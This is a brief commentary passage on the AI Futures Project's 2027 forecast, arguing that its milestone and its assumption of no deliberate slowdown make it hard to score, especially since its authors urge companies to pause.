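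The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is numerical but could still be difficult to score. Its milestone depends on which workers a company would rather give up, a choice that companies are unlikely to face. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but its authors are urging companies to pause, and if they succeed, it will never be scored.
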